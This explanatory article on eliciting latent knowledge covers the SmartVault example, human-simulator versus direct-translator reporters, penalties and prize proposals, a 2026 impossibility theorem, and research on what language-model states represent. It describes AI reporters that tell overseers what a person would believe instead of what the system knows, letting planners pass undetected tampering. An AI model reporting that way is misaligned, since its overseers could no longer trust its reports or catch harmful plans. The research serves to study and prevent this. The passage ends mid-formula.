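# Human Simulator or Direct Translator: Do a Trained Model's Answers Report the World or What People Would Say?

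## What are the human simulator and the direct translator?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They worry about what a model learns when people reward it for answers they recognise as right. The model may become what they call a direct translator, which reports what it internally represents about the world. Or it may become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the available evidence and gives that as its answer.

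Both terms are still current. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses them to introduce a training method for large language models, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The distinction also raises an older problem in philosophy. We can't say that an answer reports the world, rather than an opinion about the world, without some account of what the answer is about.

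### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues work with one imaginary case throughout. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with a camera and many sensors and actuators. Its owner cannot operate them, so an AI system does. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage a human viewer would rate highly.

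Some of these plans are simple enough for a person to follow. A person can judge the others only by the footage, and would rate a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake as highly as one that protects it. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position.

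Once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer shows the room. If the predictor still forecasts that footage correctly, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. The designers' alternative is therefore to add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" In the original design, the reporter is a second output branch on the same network and shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. A reliable "No" would let the owner reject a plan without understanding how the theft worked.

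### Two ways to compute an answer

To describe the two reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor with a simple internal structure. It uses a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from A to B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A. A variable can be coarse (whether the diamond is in the room) or very fine (the voltage on a wire). The predictor fixes the early footage and the planned actions at their known values, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other variables, and reads off the part for the later footage. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber tampers with the camera, that tampering must appear somewhere in the distribution.

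The person who labels the training data also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. They see the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infer probabilities for everything else in the net, and answer using whichever variables are relevant to the question.

The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to the value that covers its location. It doesn't need to predict how anyone would interpret the footage.

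The *human simulator* takes only the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on these and outputs the result. It doesn't use anything else the predictor worked out, such as information about robbers or fake diamonds. Christiano and colleagues describe the translator as filling in what the human *should* believe, and the simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe after seeing that video and those actions.

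The simulator and the translator can differ in the probabilities they report as well as in their yes-or-no answers. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe on camera, and a person watching the footage would put the chance of tampering at 50% if the diamond looked safe and 0% otherwise. The simulator then reports a 25% chance of tampering (0.5 × 0.5), because it combines the predictor's probabilities for the footage with the person's estimate of tampering given that footage. The translator reports the predictor's probability of tampering, which might be 2% or 90%.

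Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier than this. They argue that a predictor could work this way at least in part, and that it would be odd for a good training method to fail in the simple case and succeed in a messier one. That is enough to state the problem, but it is less clear how well either description would fit the inside of an actual trained network, where nobody has labelled the variables and a reporter might partly translate directly and partly simulate a human.

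### Where they agree and where they part

Four kinds of case are enough to compare the two reporters.

| Case | Diamond present? | Video shows diamond? | Human verdict: is it in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Open theft | No | No | No |
| 3. Theft with tampering a human notices | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Theft with tampering no human could notice | No | Yes | Yes |

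A fake screen illustrates the two kinds of tampering. The robber puts up a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal, then steals the real diamond. If the screen rips on camera, a viewer realises what has happened (case 3). If it never rips, and nothing else reveals the theft, the viewer continues to believe that the diamond is safe (case 4).

If the predictor has the facts right, the direct translator's answers match the column for whether the diamond is present. The human simulator's answers match the column for the human verdict. The two columns are the same in cases 1 to 3 but differ in case 4, where the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes".

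The middle column rules out a cruder reporter that only checks whether the picture contains a diamond. When the screen rips, that reporter answers "Yes", the labeller marks the answer wrong, and training corrects it. The human simulator therefore has to be as good as a person at spotting torn screens and other signs of tampering, which is why answers to the first three cases cannot expose it.

The trainers can label those three cases with confidence. In the basic version of the proposal, a weak AI operates the vault while the training data are collected, so the people watching can easily see any tampering. Tampering that people can't detect appears only later, when a stronger system makes the plans and the reporter has already been trained. Training on human answers therefore gives both reporters the same score. If it produces the simulator, the planner again has an incentive to choose plans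 that fool people, because the check meant to catch those plans passes them.

The simulator need not be deceitful. It might have no aims at all and compute an answer to a different question from the one its owner has in mind.

Friedl, Ward and their co-authors call an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it matches what the system itself takes to be most probable. If a theft is so clever that the predictor misses it too, the direct translator answers "Yes", which is honest but false. The goal of ELK is honesty, so a model doesn't have to report facts it never picked up.

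The problem can also arise without cameras. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct, then judges code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It could give either the correct verdict or the one the engineer would have given. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because another program, rather than a person, may grade the answers.

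### What an answer is about

These definitions depend heavily on the word "represents". If the translator reports what the predictor represents about the room, then some of the predictor's states must be about the room. Philosophers call what a state or sentence is about its *content*, which determines the conditions under which the state or sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than, say, heat. A *theory of content* is meant to explain which facts give a state one content rather than another.

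Christiano and colleagues work without such a theory. They list informal signs that a model knows something. For instance, the question concerns a real thing with observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with that thing. The correlation must also help explain why the model does well on its training objective. Beyond these signs, they leave the final decision to human judgement. This is probably good enough when the diamond is plainly in the room or plainly gone.

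Direct translation is harder to define when the human's concept is a poor one. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that models flu as the work of viruses and has to answer people who blame it on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, they want the AI to agree that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, they want the AI to deny that miasma was present, even though the people might well suspect it. Both answers seem sensible, but they are also judgments about what the word "miasma" refers to. A general rule that produced them would be a theory of content, or a good part of one.

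Any such theory has to allow for *misrepresentation*, which occurs when a state's content does not fit the facts. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms when she sees a cat. Most people would say she has made a mistake. But on a crude theory, where a state means whatever causes it, her belief means "a cat or a small fox is there", because both cause it, and so it is true. The *disjunction problem* is the difficulty of explaining why a state that both A and B can cause means A rather than "A or B".

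In the undetectable theft, the human simulator outputs "Yes". If the state behind that output means that the diamond is in the room, the state misrepresents the room. If it means that a person watching the footage would believe the diamond is in the room, the state is accurate, and the owner is misled only by reading the output as plain English. English usage does not settle which of these the state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the meaning that people give a thing by convention, as with a stop sign, from the content that a thought has without any convention. The word "Yes" on the owner's screen has its meaning by convention. No convention covers the activations inside the network, so their content, if they have any, must come from somewhere else.

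The candidates for that content can be *distal* (far) or *proximal* (near) causes. When someone sees a dog, a causal chain runs from the dog through the light and the retina to a state in the brain. The dog is a distal cause of that state, and the pattern on the retina is a proximal one. People see and act on distant objects, so a theory has to explain why the state is about the dog when both causes reliably precede it.

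The difficulty is clearer with some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets are then in error if they represent the direction of safe sediment, but correct if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Fred Dretske, the philosopher who raised the case, thought that his own theory, as it then stood, gave no way to choose between the two descriptions.

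In the SmartVault, the causal chain runs from the diamond through light and photodetectors to the footage. In training, it continues through a human's judgement to the label used to reward or correct the reporter. Tampering can break the chain at almost any point. Christiano and colleagues list ways that footage of people who seem safe and well could mislead: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may face a moving picture, or the people on screen may be actors. The footage looks the same in each case, despite its different causes. A direct translator tracks the start of the chain, here the diamond, while a human simulator tracks something nearer to the label, what the footage would lead a person to think.

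### Theories of content and the two reporters

Philosophers disagree about which facts fix content, and five approaches bear on the vault. According to *teleosemantics*, a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected the state, or the system that uses it, to do. Causal theorists start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, and then try to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not. The rule-following approach concerns what fact makes "plus" mean addition and not "quus", a function that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far and gives 5 on a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces this approach to Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. According to *interpretationism*, a system has the beliefs that the best overall interpretation of it assigns.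 In structural theories, content depends on whether relations among internal states match relations among the things represented, and whether the system succeeds at its tasks because of that match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies these theories to language models.

Philosophers have mostly applied these theories to a different worry about AI, which is whether the states of a model trained to predict text represent the text or the things it describes. This resembles the worry about reporters. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might become less comprehensible as they reach and surpass human abilities. It would then become less and less clear, they wrote, whether the models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*,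 a 2026 paper, argues from teleosemantics that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. States directed at human beliefs are more or less what one would expect to find in a human simulator.

Are these one worry or two, and do theories of content help with either? We might use a theory of content to work out what each reporter's states mean, and so whether the simulator's "Yes" in the undetectable theft is a false claim about the diamond or a true claim about what a viewer would say. The vault's owner would also want help predicting or controlling which of the two reporters training will produce.

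## Why does training on human answers not settle which reporter is learned?

Training adjusts a reporter's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the reporter's answers differ more from the labels. The two reporters have the same loss when all the labels are correct, but the simulator can have a lower loss when some are wrong.

Suppose a person labels 1,000 videos, and clever tampering fools them in 50. A translator that is always right about the room matches 950 of the labels, while a simulator matches all 1,000 because it repeats the 50 mistakes. The simulator can repeat them only if they follow from something it can compute. If the person had instead hit the wrong key 50 times at random, neither reporter could predict when, and both would match about 950.

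Christiano and colleagues thought that developers could probably deal with bad labels. The loss function could count an answer as wrong only when a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative. An AI critic could point out how the labeller might be mistaken, so that the labeller leaves out doubtful cases. If a few bad labels did cause training to produce the simulator, their unusually large influence should make them detectable, and someone could recheck or drop them.

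None of this helps when the labels are already perfect. Which reporter is learned then depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters to lower the loss, and it wasn't obvious to Christiano and colleagues which reporter it would find.

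"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines possible remedies through a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, because the goal is a strategy that works however the predictor thinks. A proposal that loses this game might still work on most real systems.

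### Labels from people who know more

So far the labels have come from someone who only watches the footage. A trusted person could instead operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that simulates the observer would then contradict the operator's label, while the translator would match it, provided the predictor detected the tampering.

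However, a person can understand the operator's trick. A more thorough simulator could work out what someone would conclude after checking for all hundred vulnerabilities. It would answer wrongly only where the predictor had also missed the trick, and the translator would answer wrongly there too, so their losses would again be equal. The two reporters give different answers when a stronger AI finds an attack that no person would know to look for, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics unknown to people.

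AI assistants might close that gap by doing research and explaining the results to the operator, who could then label tampering that nobody could have recognized before. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and able, which is a strong assumption. They object that the predictor learned through gradient descent, and science that people can follow might need far more computation to learn as much. In their example, a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need much more computation to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a solution that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, so that nobody has an economic reason to do without it. Within that limit, a reporter could simulate the best-informed people that assisted science can produce and still miss tampering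 that only the predictor has learned to model.

Perhaps people could learn what gradient descent has learned. A speculative method called *imitative generalization* searches for the change to the human's own model of the world that lets people predict the footage best. People then use the improved model to operate the vault and label the videos. Ideally, they would learn about transistors and keep their old concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the most predictive model might have no variable for diamonds, and someone who adopted it could predict every pixel without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

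Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that renders it as video. We might eventually match parts of the code to everyday objects, and the match might seem obvious in hindsight. But finding it would mean building a direct translator by hand. Christiano and colleagues could not say how people would recognise the right match for whatever model they were given.

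### Penalties on the simulator

If no affordable set of labels separates the two reporters, something besides their answers has to. A *regulariser* is a penalty on some feature of the reporter's parameters or computation. Training then minimises

loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

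Penalising complexity can fail to rule out the simulator, because the translator may be the more complex of the two. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's, but that dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger. Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To report an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much space to store. The human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly than that,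 so the simulator is the simpler program when the patterns are large enough.

A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to run a person's reasoning through the entire human model to answer a single question. But the predictor has 10¹³ variables, and even looking up an answer could involve a great many of them. The penalty still favors the translator if the simulator's inference problems are harder than this lookup. Some are impossibly hard, such as reading an encrypted message, but the translator can't solve those either, so they give it no advantage. The training set would need problems that are hard for a simulator and easy for a reporter with access to what really happened. Christiano and colleagues had no good method for making such problems but couldn't rule them out, and they found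 this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the states it reads. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which is the last thing the predictor works out. In the earlier example of the robber who puts up a fake screen, the translator can answer "No" once the predictor has inferred that the robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will later rip.

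This penalty fails when a cautious robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, the predictor's states show that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter could therefore save time by answering "Yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty rewards it, and the reporter then wrongly answers "Yes" when a theft goes undetected, which is the case that matters.

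Another difference is that a translator works with only one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give gibberish if someone rearranged the variables. The simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works well with. A simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, quickly checking that it is attached to that one, and answering nonsense if it isn't. The description takes up parameters, but perhaps not many, because a predictor that models low-level physics could have an enormous number of variables that all obey the same few laws.

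The last of these penalties compares answers across different inputs. A simulator's answers can each look reasonable and still form an odd pattern together. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. For some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, such as repeated access to one place in memory, that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this but people have not, so for these plans it predicts a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while a person would predict 2%.

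The simulator has to explain all that reassuring footage as a human would. It splits the 50% evenly, giving a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the footage, but two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, without the strange negative correlation, so a penalty on such correlations would fall on the simulator.

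A more elaborate simulator could search for places where its answers would form a suspicious pattern and adjust them. To do this, it would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human's might reveal enough of these errors without many runs of the whole predictor, and it would use trivial compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would favour the translator by a wide margin.

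Most of these counterexamples assume a predictor so large, or so foreign to human thought, that translating it takes more work than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible for some future systems but did not show that any actual predictor fits the description. In 2021, Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

### What the 2022 prize added

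In January and February 2022 the centre invited the public to propose better solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample listed so far. The judges then described new situations in which the winning ideas would fail.

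Several entrants started with two worlds that produce identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen undetectably. Only the direct translator answers differently in the two worlds, so these entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

A simulator can earn this reward without translating anything. It estimates which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage and how probable each would seem, then picks one at random, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness. Its answers can now differ between the two worlds, and they depend on the same states that register the theft, but only as they might depend on a roll of dice. Such dependence therefore doesn't show that a reporter is translating what the predictor has computed.

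One possible fix is to reward variation in the reporter's answers only when it helps another AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could encode information about that state in its choice of words, regardless of what the answers mean. If the designers prevent this, it could encode the information in its answers about details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The designers can exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering occurred.

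Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. Suppose the robber puts up the fake screen in one second, then halves the time on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the camera never records it going up. The translator answers much the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator jumps from "No" to "Yes", although the world has hardly changed. However, it is hard to tell from the predictor how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the facts, so the translator's answers would be the ones that jump.

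Other entrants proposed starting with a predictor so simple that translating it is easier than simulating a person, then updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. But the predictor may later acquire a second way of modelling the world that has little in common with the first. Extending the translator to cover the new part could add more complexity than using a human simulator for it. The reporter would then likely translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

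Training on a series of increasingly careful human judges, in the hope that the reporter will extrapolate to the truth, has a similar weakness. The reporter might instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any in the training data, and a good enough plan could still fool that judge.

Requiring several independently trained reporters to agree would help only if some of them were already translators. For someone who had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues instead recommend training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reports tampering. When reporters that did equally well in training disagree, the reassuring ones are more likely to be simulators. Christiano and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if training rewarded any of the reporters for sounding alarming or for being different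 from the others.

### The impossibility theorem

Each of these counterexamples defeats a particular strategy. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about a class of strategies. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets whose arrows represent causal effects. Besides ordinary variables, the diagrams contain an agent's decisions and a utility that measures how well the agent does.

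Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report. Y is whether the sun was shining, and M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the report's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from Y to the measurements, because sunshine influences them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question Q to the AI's answer D, because the AI receives them before it answers. The reward in training is the utility U, which depends on the question, the answer and the measurements. There is no arrow from Y to U, because the developers have no record of the sunshine to base a reward on.

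A variable is *observable* for a decision-maker if it feeds directly into the decision, and *latent* otherwise. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he found the planet with a telescope. ELK is about variables that are latent for the people asking the questions. The AI may observe these variables or just be better at inferring them. For example, a drone's operator can have all the readings from its laser scanner and still not know the shape of anything in front of the drone, while the drone's AI infers the shapes from the same readings.

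The diagram also describes *distributional shifts*, which are changes in how variables get their values. For example, using reports from a hotter country might shift the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy, or way of choosing answers, for every possible shift. An agent is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest expected utility possible under its shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams, so every report shows no wind, and the developers check the AI's answers against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the report and make its best guess from the other measurements.

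To make their notions of truthful and honest answers exact, Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the environment as it really is and another for the environment as the agent models it. An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in the real environment. It is *honest* if and only if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

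Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

Here Pr_A is probability in the agent's model and o is everything the agent observes when it answers. A policy is honest if all its answers are, and an agent is honest if all its policies are. This definition considers only the agent's best guess, not how confident it is. A reporter that gave theft a 40% chance would be honest if it answered that the diamond was in the room, though the vault's owner would surely want to know about the risk of theft.

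An honest answer can be false because whoever gives it lacks information or has a bad model of the situation. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two football referees. The first has linesmen who are right 99% of the time and reasonably repeats one of their rare mistakes. The second has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call, believing that someone has bribed them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent has neither problem, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. They rule out a lack of information by assuming that the agent's observations always determine Y. To rule out a bad model, they use a theorem from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which shows that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt prove this by recovering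 the model from the agent's choices. They apply different mixtures of changes to the environment and find the points at which the best decision switches. These points determine the arrows and probabilities in the causal diagram.

An agent's *regret* is the utility it loses by falling short of the best policy. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to it. A capable enough agent therefore gives the true value of Y a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct. The theorem holds for almost all environments where the best policy depends on what the environment is like and the agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects its utility. Answering questions about the weather meets the second condition, but operating a vault does not.

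To train for honesty by rewarding true answers, developers need someone to judge which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator E and give the agent a utility of 1 when its answer matches E's best guess and 0 when it doesn't.

Suppose first that the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth. In those cases the agent gets more reward by giving the expected verdict, so every robustly capable agent will do so and is therefore an evaluation simulator. The example with 1,000 labelled videos is one instance of this.

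The impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator is right on every distribution in the training set S but wrong on at least one outside it, and that the training reward follows the evaluator's best guess. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that are robustly capable on S, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

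The proof compares two utility functions. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards the answer that matches the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes on S, the same policies are optimal for both functions there. An agent that is optimal for matching the evaluator on every distribution is therefore also optimal for giving true answers on S, so it counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. The agent still matches the evaluator on the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, even though a different answer is more probable under the agent's own model.

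In the vault example, the three cases that people can label belong to S, and the undetectable theft is outside it. This argument doesn't need Richens and Everitt's theorem, so their restrictions on the environment don't apply to it. Friedl and colleagues also say that their results apply to systems that aren't agents in the ordinary sense, such as Scientist AI, a design proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

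### Ways round the theorem

The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues summarize their result as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, which is slightly broader than the theorem. Gradient descent may respond only to a reporter's answers and still have an inductive bias towards one kind of reporter. If someone showed that gradient descent reliably leads to translators, the developers would no longer have to allow for every robustly capable agent, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

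The theorem also gives no probabilities. A strategy that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 would fail the test of certainty, as would one that never produced an honest agent. Experiments on real models are needed to measure how often each kind of reporter is learned in practice.

Strategies that look inside the model can also escape the theorem. A penalty on computation time can distinguish two reporters that give identical answers, so a strategy that includes such a penalty need not be indifferent between them. Developers might also base feedback on interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal states represent, as Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. But the strategy must also favour the translator, and Christiano and colleagues give counterexamples in which penalties that distinguish the two reporters favour the simulator in some situations.

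Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. When the developers ask about sunshine, for example, the agent's model has a variable for sunshine, and the question refers to it. The theorem therefore holds even when nobody disputes what the questions and answers mean. So a theory of content that fixed the meaning of every variable would not by itself stop training from producing an evaluation simulator.

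Without this assumption, even the goal is hard to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world, and they leave the question open.

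## Does a model trained to predict text represent the text or the world?

Friedl and colleagues assume that their weather AI has a variable for sunshine, but a language model may not have one. Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Their internal states might track sunshine itself, or only the word "sunshine" and the words that tend to appear near it.

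Williams calls the case for doubt the challenge from *text-boundedness*. Many language models take in and produce only text, and they learn only from text and people's ratings of their answers, so it is hard to see how their states could be about anything except text. He illustrates the worry with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two English speakers on separate desert islands talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It may reply to a message about coconuts much as a person would, but it cannot connect the signal with a coconut. Bender and Koller think a model that has only text is in the same position.

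Many current models also take in images, and some control robots, so the challenge no longer covers every system. It still applies to whatever a model has learned from text alone.

### Three things a state could be about

Suppose a language model has an internal state that tracks how far east a city is, so its value is higher when the model reads "Boston" than when it reads "Denver". This state could represent at least three things.

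A model's internal state could represent *word statistics*, such as how often a city's name appears near other words. Reno and Las Vegas are both Nevada cities famous for casinos, so their names appear near similar words. An internal state that tracked only these statistics might place the two cities close together, although they are more than 500 km apart.

It could instead be about *what writers believe*. Most people who write about Reno know that it isn't next to Las Vegas, but many would guess that it lies east of Los Angeles, since Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast and Reno is well inland.

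The state could instead be about how things are. Reno is slightly west of Los Angeles, because the California coast slants to the south-east. If the state represents Reno as a little to the east, it matches what writers believe but is wrong about where the city is.

For most cities the three give nearly the same answer, because people know roughly where cities are and tend to mention neighbouring ones together. Testing the state on thousands of ordinary cities would therefore do little to show which of the three it represents. Cases where the answers differ are more informative. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. He also imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. People would then still be most likely to finish the sentence "The capital of Poland is"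 with "Warsaw", although that would be false.

### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known evidence that predicting text can produce internal states about something other than text comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained *probes*, small separate classifiers that predict some feature from a model's internal activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites later work in which even a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was over 99% accurate.

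A probe can succeed without the model using the feature. Othello-GPT might store only the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules during its own training and works out the board from them. To test this, researchers edited the activations so that a square appeared to have changed colour. The model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, this worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The researchers also left a quarter of the possible games, all starting with the same first move, out of the model's training, and the model did equally well on them.

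Later research, however, described in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent method. These heuristics seem to be a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right.

Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves completely determine the board. A list of moves can't be wrong about where the pieces are, the way a travel guide can be wrong about Reno. Adam Shai and colleagues came closer to the harder case by generating sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. These systems move between hidden states, each of which produces visible symbols with certain probabilities, so the symbols are evidence about the hidden state but don't settle it. A network that learned to predict the symbols also came to encode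 how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. Predicting data can evidently lead a network to track what produces it. But no one wrote these sequences, so they contained nothing like a widespread false belief.

### Maps and timelines

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported similar results for ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of places and historical figures, among other inputs, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates and dates from the models' activations. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Their probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91 for places around the world. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn grounded representations of the real world rather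 than a collection of superficial statistics.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well superficial statistics could predict these facts by repeating the analysis with *static word embeddings*. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words it tends to appear near. Each name is represented by the average of its words' lists, so no network reads the name and word order makes no difference. On the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

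The language models did considerably better. Barenholtz found that their advantage was mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and that every method ordered items poorly within a country or century. Richer word associations could explain this pattern, since places in one country share words for its language and institutions, but those words are little help in locating a place within the country.

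Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names, because averaged word vectors can't distinguish two towns that share a name. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. He concludes that a probe's success can't by itself distinguish a representation of a place from the associations of its name. He doesn't claim to have shown that language models contain nothing more, and his comparison doesn't cover experiments that edit a model's activations, such as those on Othello.

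Why should word associations contain a map in the first place? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of two words, and P_ij the frequency with which they appear near each other. For the months of the year, they find that approximately

P_ij = P_i × P_j × C(d_ij),

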